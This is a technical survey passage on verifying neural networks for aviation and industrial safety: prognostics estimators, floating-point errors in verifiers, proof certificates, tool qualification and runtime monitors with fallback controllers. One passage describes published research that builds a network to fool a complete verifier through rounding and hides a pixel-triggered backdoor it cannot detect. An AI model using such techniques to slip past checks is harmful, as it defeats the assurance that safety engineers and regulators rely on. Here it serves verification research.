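Overestimating remaining life can leave a worn bearing in service until it fails, while underestimating it can lead to the replacement of a healthy part, which wastes the money the estimator was supposed to save. The effect of an error also depends on the age of the part. *Computational framework for real-time diagnostics and prognostics of aircraft actuation systems* (2020) describes a method that tends to underestimate the remaining life of healthy flight control actuators. This causes no unnecessary replacements, because the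 estimate is still long.

According to EASA, the estimate in ForMuLA goes to maintenance staff on the ground. Ladner and colleagues mention that a similar function could inform pilots during flight, when nobody can check the estimate by inspecting the bearing.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) makes trained networks, sample properties and test data public. The three versions in the verifier competition contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs.

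### Stability: small sensor errors, small changes

Sensors are noisy, so a small error in the readings shouldn't change the estimate much. Let x̂ be a recorded history and f the estimator. Some of the readings may vary by up to a fraction δ of their recorded values, while the rest stay fixed. The estimator is stable at x̂ if

|f(x) − f(x̂)| ≤ ε

for every history x in that range. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, point out that this differs from stability in control theory, the property that a Lyapunov function proves.

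Turning the definition into a query requires running the network once, on x̂. If the network estimates 90 hours and ε is 20, the verifier looks for a history in the range with an estimate below 70 or above 110.

An invented estimator with only two vibration readings, an early one v₁ and a late one v₂, shows how the outcome depends on the size of the errors:

f = 200 − 50v₂ − 100·ReLU(v₂ − v₁).

The estimate falls as the latest vibration level rises, and it falls further if vibration has grown since the early reading. For v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1.4, the estimate is 90 hours.

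| Readings that vary | By up to | Range of the estimate | Within 20 hours of 90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 74.5 to 105.5 hours | Proved |
| Early only | 10% | 80 to 100 hours | Proved |
| Late only | 10% | 69 to 111 hours | Refuted |
| Both | 10% | 59 to 121 hours | Refuted |
| Both | 20% | 28 to 144 hours | Refuted |

The last query is also harder to decide than the others because, at 20 percent, the late reading can fall below the early one, so the ReLU could be either active or inactive.

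A longer window adds inputs, but inputs that stay fixed make little difference to verification. Each of the competition's queries varies 2 to 16 readings by 5 to 40 percent. Real noise affects every reading, and with hundreds of varying inputs a verifier would have to split ReLUs instead of input ranges. A calibration error is easier to handle if it scales every reading from one sensor by the same factor. An extra layer in front of the network can apply that factor, as in the brightness queries for the runway classifier, so the query has a single input however long the window is.

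A single tolerance ε treats both directions of error alike, although an overestimate is usually the more dangerous one. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, allows separate limits. With an upper limit u(x̂) and a lower limit l(x̂), a network with one output is stable if

max over x of max(f(x) − u(x̂), l(x̂) − f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first difference is positive when the estimate is too high, and the second is positive when it is too low. In the example, an engineer might accept any estimate from 60 to 100 hours. The hypothetical estimator then fails even with errors of 5 percent, because its estimate can reach 105.5 hours. The limits can depend on the recorded history, so a developer could require more precision for a bearing near the end of its life.

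### Monotonicity: more damage, no longer life

If signs of damage grow, the estimated life must not get longer. In symbols, for a history x that shows at least as much damage as the recorded history x̂,

f(x) ≤ f(x̂).

The right-hand side is again a constant, so the verifier searches for a history x whose estimate exceeds it. Like the wildfire intensity query, this one compares each altered input only with the starting point, so it doesn't rule out an estimate that falls and then partly recovers as damage grows.

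Deciding which histories show "at least as much damage" is difficult because higher readings do not always mean more damage. Suppose the early reading in the invented estimator rises from 1 to 1.2 and the late one stays at 1.4. The estimate goes up from 90 hours to 110, which is sensible because the vibration has grown more slowly. But a verifier would report a violation if the definition counted raising any or all of the readings as showing at least as much damage.

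One solution is to multiply both readings by a common factor s between 1 and 1.2. The estimate is then 200 − 110s, which falls from 90 hours to 68 as s increases, so the property holds. Letting each reading rise separately would therefore give the opposite result from raising them together on the same network, although both queries could be described as "monotonicity".

In one place, Kirov and colleagues use "monotonicity" to describe a damage indicator's sequence of values within the window, rather than how the estimate responds to that indicator. The competition's monotonicity queries shift readings by 5 to 20 percent. Before treating a counterexample as a defect, a developer should check whether a bearing that is actually wearing out could produce the altered sequence of readings.

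### If-then properties

A constant estimate would satisfy both stability and monotonicity, just as a constant score satisfies the wildfire intensity property. The competition's third kind of property rules out a constant estimate by requiring the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

For the invented estimator, one such property could be that the estimate is at most 50 hours whenever both readings are between 3 and 4. This holds because 50v₂ is then at least 150. If the property also requires that the estimate not be negative, it fails, because the estimator predicts a remaining life of −100 hours when v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 4.

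An if-then property doesn't depend on a recorded history, so it can cover a much larger region than a stability query. But someone who knows the bearing has to supply the expected range. If that range comes from the same data as the training examples, the property may repeat errors in the data.

### From recorded histories to all histories

The requirement behind these properties is global: the estimator should be stable and monotonic for every history it may receive. A direct statement of global stability compares two arbitrary histories x and x′ that differ by no more than δ, and requires

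|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

This needs two copies of the network. The older version of the VNNLIB format couldn't state properties that apply one network several times. Version 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, can state them, but that doesn't make the query easier to decide.

Kirov and colleagues instead check local properties at the points of the test dataset, which they treat as representative. In one step, they use abstract interpretation, a form of bound calculation, to try to prove each property. In the other, simulation-based falsification, they run the network on individual inputs to look for violations.

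The claim that the local proofs represent the global property is the weak point. Most new inputs will probably fall outside the proved ranges, as with recorded images, because at most 16 readings can change in a competition query, and a new flight differs from every recorded one in nearly all its readings. Kirov and colleagues leave experimental evidence for the reduction and mathematical bounds on its error to future work.

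### What the competition results add

Collins first entered the estimator in the 2022 competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives the same three networks and the same perturbation ranges as the 2026 edition.

In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN decided every query about the estimator, which shows that current tools can handle networks of this size, at least when few readings vary. The refutation rate of 37 percent is less informative about the estimator itself, because it mixes three kinds of property and some of the queries are severe. If 16 readings are each wrong by 40 percent, an engineer might expect a large change in the estimate. To inform a maintenance decision, the rate would have to be based on error sizes from the sensors' specifications and a tolerance from the maintenance schedule.

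### Which assurance objectives ForMuLA addresses

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that the data, the training and the resulting model are fit for their function. It concludes from ForMuLA that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, which are all among EASA's certification objectives.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes stability, which concerns small disturbances around the training data, from robustness, which concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, such as a bearing at the highest permitted temperature. The competition uses "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability, so a successful "robustness" query may provide no evidence about inputs near that boundary.

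Cofer also explains why ordinary software testing can miss unintended behaviour in neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests run, because code that no test runs may do something nobody asked for. This measure is little help with a neural network, since nearly every input runs through the same calculations and full coverage is easy to reach. Checking formal properties is another way to search for unintended behaviour, but it can find only behaviour that somebody has thought to describe.

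Some objectives need other evidence:

- **Data quality.** ForMuLA used statistical methods for this part. A verifier takes the trained network as given and can't show that the training data include enough worn bearings.
- **Stability of the learning algorithm.** EASA lists this alongside the stability of the trained model. It concerns how much the network would change if the training data changed. A query about one fixed set of weights doesn't address it.
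- **Large models.** EASA states that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The 2025 results don't overturn this, because those queries vary so few readings.

Collins and EASA also describe the project's standing differently. Cofer says it proposes formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning evidence that a regulator would accept. EASA says the report is meant to show opportunities and doesn't recommend specific methods or tools. An applicant could cite ForMuLA as a precedent for the approach, but not as approval of a particular verifier or of the bearing estimator.

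EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning. The project's three EASA use cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and visual inspection for maintenance, so it did not continue with the bearing estimator.

### A cooling tower at CERN

The bearing estimator only gives advice to people, but researchers at CERN have also verified a network that controls a machine in a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as an approximation of model predictive control, in which a conventional controller uses a model of the plant to calculate the best next actions and repeats the calculation at every step. The network learns to imitate that controller's decisions.

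One of the properties in the cooling tower study asks whether the controller can ever run the fans in a given speed range, from v_min to v_max. Most properties in verification require something of every input, whereas this one requires only that a suitable input exists. Fink and colleagues show how to turn it around. The verifier receives the opposite claim:

for every input x, the fan speed lies outside [v_min, v_max].

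A counterexample to this claim is an input for which the network chooses a speed in the range. SAT is therefore the desired result, although it usually indicates a problem. UNSAT would prove that the controller never uses that range, which might mean that training has left part of the fans' capacity unused.

If the input set includes physically impossible combinations of temperatures and flows, a proof of a safety property still covers all the possible ones. But when the verifier finds an input that produces a particular fan speed, that input might be one of the impossible combinations, so an engineer has to check it. Simulation can often supply a realistic example, so the verifier is needed mainly to show that no input in the set produces that speed.

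Fink and colleagues report that the properties in the cooling tower study all fit this framework of input and output conditions. They are less positive about model checking, in which a general-purpose tool explores the possible states of a program. Model checkers can express complicated requirements about behaviour over time and can work directly on the code that runs the plant. But according to the literature and CERN's own experience, they are unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs, because there are enormous numbers of states and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to analyse.

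### When one query can protect a temperature limit

A plant's safety requirement usually concerns what happens over time, as in Fink and colleagues' example that a temperature must never exceed 60°C. A single query about fan speed doesn't prove this, but it can sometimes supply the missing step in the proof.

Suppose that the load heats the water by at most 2 degrees a minute, and that a fan running at a fraction v of full speed cools it by 4v degrees. The new temperature is then at most

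T + 2 − 4v.

Water below 58 degrees can't exceed 60 within the next minute, whatever the fan does. Water between 58 and 60 can't get warmer if the fan speed v is at least 0.5. So the engineer needs only one open-loop query, which checks that v is at least 0.5 for every input with T between 58 and 60. If the verifier proves this, water that starts at or below 60 degrees stays at or below 60 at every one-minute step.

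This shortcut fails if the fan responds a minute late. Water at 57.9 degrees with the fan off then reaches 59.9 degrees after one minute and can reach 61.9 after two, even though the network satisfies the query throughout. Fink and colleagues list delayed consequences as one reason why requirements over time don't always reduce to single queries. The alternatives are the closed-loop methods used for aircraft, which again need an accurate model of the plant. Lyapunov and barrier functions look attractive for temperature control, but finding valid ones for large networks is still a research problem.

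### What industrial safety standards say

IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries. It covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and actuators that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues note that the standard doesn't address the use of neural networks in these systems.

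So a plant operator faces no explicit ban, but has no set of requirements to meet either. This gap matters most if a network is to trigger the emergency shutdown. A network that only regulates a cooling fan can run alongside a conventional safety system that triggers a shutdown if the temperature gets too high. The safety argument then doesn't have to depend on the network, though a network that caused frequent shutdowns would still be a poor controller.

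Fink and colleagues name other standards that have started to address machine learning, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469, which recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also derive a division of labour from these documents. A safety engineer identifies the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a measurable limit, and a formal methods expert writes the query. The three often have to repeat the process because each can understand "stable" or "safe" differently. The bearing estimator has the same problem with "more damage", because a reasonable network can fail verification even when the term has been given a plausible mathematical definition.

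CERN plans to start applying these newer standards to its own neural network projects. None of them changes IEC 61511, so a process plant that followed all three would still have to persuade its assessor that these standards are an acceptable basis for a safety function.

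## From the proved model to the installed software

A verifier reads a network from a file and usually treats its arithmetic as exact. The aircraft runs a compiled program that rounds after every operation, may store the weights with fewer digits, and may add numbers in a different order. A property proved for the network in the file can therefore fail in the installed program, even if the verifier works correctly.

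### When the order of addition decides the alarm

Most machine learning software stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, float32, which keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits). Near ten million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1 apart, so the computer rounds every result there to a whole number. Suppose a detector's score is the sum of 10,000,000, 0.4, 0.4 and −10,000,000, and the alarm sounds above 0.5.

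| Order of addition | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 10,000,000 | 0 | Off |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 10,000,000 − 10,000,000 | 1 | On |
| 10,000,000 − 10,000,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 | On |

The exact answer is 0.8. In the first row, the computer rounds away each 0.4 as soon as it adds it. In the second, it rounds 10,000,000.8 up to 10,000,001.

Trained networks rarely add numbers this unequal, but smaller rounding errors occur in every sum. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about n·u times the total of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. With 3,072 inputs, the bound is about 0.02 percent of that total. In a 16-bit format with u = 2⁻¹¹, it is 150 percent, which is useless as a guarantee.

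Developers often can't control the order of addition. Parallel processors split a long sum among many units and combine the partial results, and software libraries switch between algorithms for the same layer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that an ONNX file doesn't prescribe an order either. They translated 208 refuted queries from ONNX into the programming language C and found two whose counterexamples no longer worked. Because of such differences, an input that barely violates a property in one program may barely satisfy it in another, which is why the 2025 verifier competition accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance.

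Rounding can even break monotonicity. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in float32 it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for an x about three millionths larger. The computer rounds the new denominator from 16.0000029 up to 16.0000038, which outweighs the increase in the numerator. A fire detector that ended in SoftSign could therefore give a stronger fire a slightly lower score. A ReLU network without negative weights avoids this if it always adds terms in the same order and no number overflows, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller one.

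Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, changes the network. If every weight has to be a multiple of 1/8, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25, and an input of 4 contributes 1.0 to the sum instead of 1.2. The developer therefore has to verify the network after quantisation. If the quantised network uses only integers, the order of addition no longer affects the result, because computers add integers exactly unless the sum overflows. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) translates the exact integer calculation into a mixed integer program, so the proof covers the arithmetic that the processor performs.

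### Proofs that turned out to be false

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed integer programming. They used two small image classifiers and 32 test images for each. For every image, the search had three steps:

1. Adjust the brightness until MIPVerify only just proves that no small change to the image alters its class.
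2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the class.
3. Make random changes of up to two ten-millionths to the pixels, staying within the permitted range, until the running network gives a different class.

They tried this on five routines for computing the convolutional layers and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. All five use the same weights, but the number of false proofs ranged from 8 out of 64 for one graphics processor routine to 32 for another, which rearranges the sums to save time. The search targets images that are barely robust, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary proof is false.

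Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, instead built a network to make MIPVerify give a wrong result. One of its neurons adds a huge number, subtracts it, then adds a signal between 0 and 1, much like the alarm example. The running network adds the signal last, so the signal is kept. The optimisation software inside MIPVerify can add in another order and lose the signal, so the neuron appears always to output zero. MIPVerify then produced a false proof that the network gives the same class for every input. This happened for all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three optimisation programs.

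A weight that large is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the smallest such weight they used, 2⁵⁴, becomes a product of weights of around 6.5. They also added the construction to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers whatever behaviour the attacker chooses. The verifier does not detect this backdoor. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, though they expect others are possible.

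An incomplete verifier's loose bounds give it some protection against false proofs. CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, did not prove robustness for any of the barely robust digit images that Jia and Rinard found in their search. But they still constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an even looser method. It calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between the two highest scores can change with the input. If the gap at an image is greater than L·ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the class. The program Murray tested uses exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it. Its certificates can still be false because the network runs in float32.

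For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual sizes, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search over the test images found none. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the million in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. After the same alteration to the other two classifiers, at least 2.5 and 7.9 percent of their certificates were false.

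Murray's normally trained classifiers are more relevant to a developer who trains the network in-house, and they suggest that float32 rounding rarely matters. But an exact-arithmetic proof doesn't show whether a network is normal or altered, so the developer still needs a separate bound on the rounding error, especially when a property holds by a small margin.

### Adding the rounding error to the proof

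Murray calculates such a limit and requires a larger gap between the scores:

gap > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the gap at the image itself, and E₂ limits it anywhere within ε of the image. If the gap is 0.50, L·ε is 0.30, E₁ is 0.05 and E₂ is 0.10, the required gap is 0.45 and the certificate holds.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the extra terms reduced the share of certified images from 95.7 to 95.5 percent for the digit classifier, but from 46.1 to 18.9 percent for a classifier of small colour photographs. Running the network in higher precision to measure the actual error raised the photograph classifier's share to 33.0 percent. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding did not reduce the share of certified images. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images, so a developer who uses shorter numbers to save memory may lose the proof.

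ERAN, an older verifier, also accounts for rounding, by enlarging its bounds at every operation. In float32, these enlargements add up so much that ERAN can prove almost nothing for four of the five classifiers on which Murray compared the two tools.

Most other verifiers have not made this change. PyRAT rounds the ends of its own intervals outwards, which keeps its calculation sound. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. The α,β-CROWN proofs for the wildfire detector therefore do not guarantee the behaviour of the rounded program. A developer could add that guarantee by raising the alarm threshold in each query by a proven limit on the rounding error.

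### Verifying the source code

Another option is to verify the program that computes the network. Software verifiers already check conventional C code, and they model rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs, each with a property to check. They established beforehand, where they could, whether each property was true. The programs range from a single activation function or layer to a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds for 450 programs and fails for 462. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

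| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most dangerous kind for certification, because it reported false properties as true. CBMC's lead is less impressive than it looks, because it answered "unsafe" 426 times and was right 305 times, while a tool that always answered "unsafe" would have been right 462 times. ESBMC made no errors. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran the competition version unchanged.

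Many of the wrong answers involve functions such as exponentials, whose code is in a standard library and is not available to the verifier. Supplying that code removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on these programs, but both tools then reached a verdict on fewer than half as many programs.

The tools did best on single layers with two to ten inputs, averaging 42 percent correct answers. For whole networks, the rate was below 10 percent. On 296 queries about small control networks, for tasks such as formation flight and spacecraft docking, only CBMC gave any answers, and 80 were correct. ESBMC solved 16 of 96 queries about networks that encode logic puzzles, the largest of which could have had only about 700 parameters, compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu prototype.

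Newer versions haven't improved steadily. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. For now, a developer could use such tools to check individual layers and activation functions, but not a complete aircraft network.

### Certificates that a simpler program can check

Besides rounding on the aircraft, another reason to doubt a proof is that the verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Others can check a counterexample, but a verifier that reports "proved" normally gives them nothing to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Marabou that also writes a certificate, which a simpler program can check without repeating the search.

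The function g(s) = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1.5) shows what such a certificate contains. Let s run from 1 to 2, and let the claim be that the output y is always above 0.9. With f as the output of the second ReLU, a violation would have to satisfy

y + 2f − s = 0 and y ≤ 0.9.

The certificate is a tree with one split and two branches:

- **Second ReLU inactive.** Here f = 0, so the equation gives y = s, which is at least 1. That contradicts y ≤ 0.9.
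- **Second ReLU active.** Here f − s + 1.5 = 0. Multiplying the first equation by 1 and this one by −2, then adding them, gives y + s − 3 = 0. Since s is at most 2, y is at least 1, which is again a contradiction.

For the second branch, the certificate only needs to store the multipliers 1 and −2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker does the additions, compares the result with the bounds, and confirms that every split covers both cases.

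On ACAS Xu queries, writing certificates added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports a larger run that produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The total of 180 matches the first four properties applied to all 45 networks. If that is what was run, only about 135 of the queries are true and could have a certificate. The certificates had 1.46 million end branches. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99 percent of these branches, and a trusted logic solver confirmed the rest.

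*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that that checker is written in C++ and calculates in floating point, so rounding could affect the check as well. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system that can also prove the new checker correct.

Size is another limit, because a certificate grows with the number of splits, which can rise exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Isac and colleagues designed their method for simplex-based verifiers, so it doesn't directly apply to α,β-CROWN, the tool used for the wildfire proofs. A valid certificate also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding error on the aircraft needs a separate argument.

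### Tool qualification under DO-330

DO-330 is the aviation standard for qualifying software tools. When a tool's output replaces a check that someone would otherwise have to make, the developer must show that the tool is reliable enough for that purpose. A verifier falls under this rule if a "proved" result replaces tests or reviews.

Certificates could make qualification much easier. If a checker confirms every proof, the developer can concentrate on showing that the checker is reliable, and the verifier can remain a large, fast and frequently updated program. The checker would still have to read the right network and property, because a valid proof about the wrong ones would not help.

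Even a small checker takes work to qualify. Murray proved the theory behind his certifier with a proof assistant, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. He compared its exact-arithmetic part with the formally verified program on three networks, and the results matched. The program that converts the network into C needs separate evidence that it is correct, because an error in the conversion goes directly into the installed software.

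It is unclear whether anyone has qualified a neural network verifier under DO-330.

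## Monitors and fallback controllers in operation

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a network that nobody has fully verified. Engineers pair the network with a monitor and a simpler fallback controller, then prove that these parts keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that this proof stays valid when the network changes, unlike a verifier's proof about the network itself.

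### How control passes to the fallback

The standard for this arrangement is F3269, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its drafting committee had unmanned aircraft in mind. It uses the term "complex function" for a network or any other component developed outside the usual aviation processes. The system works in a repeating cycle:

1. The complex function proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
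2. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by testing whether independent measurements fit a model of how the aircraft moves.
3. A safety monitor compares the command, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a trigger threshold.
4. Within the threshold, a switch passes the command on. Beyond it, the switch takes its commands from a recovery function instead.
5. The monitor may hand control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again.

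Every part except the complex function must meet the design assurance level set in the aircraft's safety assessment. The trigger threshold lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never exceed, so the recovery function can act before the aircraft reaches them. ASTM also describes a case in which the recovery function takes over and the aircraft still exceeds those limits, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays within them.

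In runtime assurance, the complex function being monitored can be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

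### The last moment to switch

An aircraft can be within every limit now and still be certain to break one soon. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the safe set, which contains only states from which a given controller can keep the aircraft within the limits for all future time. The developer has to prove that the aircraft is still in the fallback's safe set whenever the fallback takes over.

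Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards a line that it must not cross, and the fallback is to brake. With distance d to the line, speed v and braking deceleration a, the aircraft is in the safe set if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

An aircraft travelling at 10 metres per second with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from the line, it has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer stop before crossing.

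The monitor has to switch earlier than that. Suppose it checks every half-second and the brakes take another half-second to act. If the monitor leaves the network in control at one check, a full second can pass before braking starts. In that second the network might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, covering 10.5 metres and reaching 11 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 30.25 metres, so the monitor must switch if less than 40.75 metres remain.

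On a wet surface that halves the deceleration, the same calculation gives 71 metres. If the engineer assumed a dry surface, the aircraft could overrun the line by 30 metres even if the monitor, switch and brakes all worked as designed. An error in the measured position adds directly to the required distance.

Henzinger and colleagues give a general timing rule. If the monitor observes the aircraft every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, each check must look ahead 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. The first ε covers the calculation time, and the second covers the wait for the next result.

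An aeroplane in flight can't stop, so its fallback might be a circle it can hold for as long as the fuel lasts. At 60 metres per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the circle has a radius of about 1,150 metres. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, has to start turning at least that far away, and each second of delay adds 60 metres to the distance it needs.

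Some monitors simulate the fallback manoeuvre during flight and check whether it ends in a state already proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often easier than calculating the full set of safe states in advance, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors. The simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, so it can miss a safety violation between them.

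### A verified fallback can still get in the way

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used formally verified safety conditions to build a fallback for collision avoidance. The fallback takes over when only a particular action can prevent an imminent collision (Kouskoulas, Genin et al., 2021, *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*). The team also verified timing calculations for turns. In a larger project funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team applied this approach to a "watchdog" that keeps autonomous test aircraft inside a geofence. The article reports designs and proofs, but no flight results.

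It also describes how the fallback and the primary controller can work against each other. If another aircraft is circling between a drone and its destination, the fallback turns the drone away and returns control to the network, which turns the drone back towards the destination. The drone could repeat this until it runs low on fuel without breaking the separation rule.

ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching. One way is to keep the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as the other aircraft having passed. This stops the rapid switching, but a drone whose route stays blocked still doesn't reach its destination. The laboratory later studied ways to verify the network itself.

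### Checking the aircraft or checking the input

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that watch the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs, or the state of the whole aircraft. A state monitor checks the quantity that the safety requirement limits, such as distance from the edge of the taxiway. The braking calculation then proves that the requirement is met, as long as the sensor error, delay and braking performance stay within their assumed limits.

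An input monitor checks whether an image resembles those used in training, which is usually called out-of-distribution detection. Because a network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one incorrectly, developers usually have to measure how well such a monitor works, and those measurements cover only the conditions tested.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports such measurements for a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Partway through a run, conditions such as darkness began to degrade the images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the system went through 900 test runs:

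- The false-alarm rate was close to zero, even with the risk tolerance set as low as 5 percent.
- Of the runs in which the fallback took over, more than 80 percent would otherwise have ended in failure.

Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, which seems to conflict with a false-alarm rate near zero. The two figures probably differ because an alarm counted as correct whenever the network's estimate was wrong, even if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway.

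Neither figure is a miss rate, the share of dangerous failures that the monitor fails to catch. Even with no failures in 900 independent runs, one could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 run in 300 fails. Hobbs and colleagues cite one in a billion flight hours as the threshold for the most severe failures in commercial aviation.

A learned failure detector can also fail on the same inputs as the network it monitors. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that slows the aircraft when it predicts that TaxiNet, the centreline-following network, will fail. In two simulated cases, it kept the aircraft on the runway when TaxiNet alone would have steered it off. On another runway, yellow lines caused TaxiNet to fail, and the detector predicted these failures poorly because its training images contained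 no yellow lines. Running the detector and fallback reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second.

A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs agree with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. A network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image outputs eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no camera position and orientation fit all eight coordinates to within their estimated errors, at least one corner is probably wrong. The check may miss an error that leaves the four corners consistent with each other, such as mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway.

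### Trials with deliberately bad networks

Collins Aerospace built a taxiing demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, in which a network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Cofer describes three separate monitors of the aircraft's distance from that line:

- The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements.
- A conventional image-processing program detects the painted line. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS estimate.
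- An inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements when neither of the others is available.

The inertial monitor works only for short periods. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

The system can order the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor helps decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping by checking whether the image resembles the training data. The team used formal specifications to generate the program that selects a monitor and the one that issues the orders, both with a proof of correctness.

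The team tried to provoke failures by training one network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, and by training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. The monitors intervened both times. Cofer concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The demonstration supports this for the defects shown, but it did not include miss or false-alarm rates.

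One reason to use GPS for monitoring the network rather than for steering is that monitoring needs less accuracy. A position error of 2 metres may be too large for following a line smoothly but small enough for a monitor to keep the wheels off the grass. Cofer questions whether developers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

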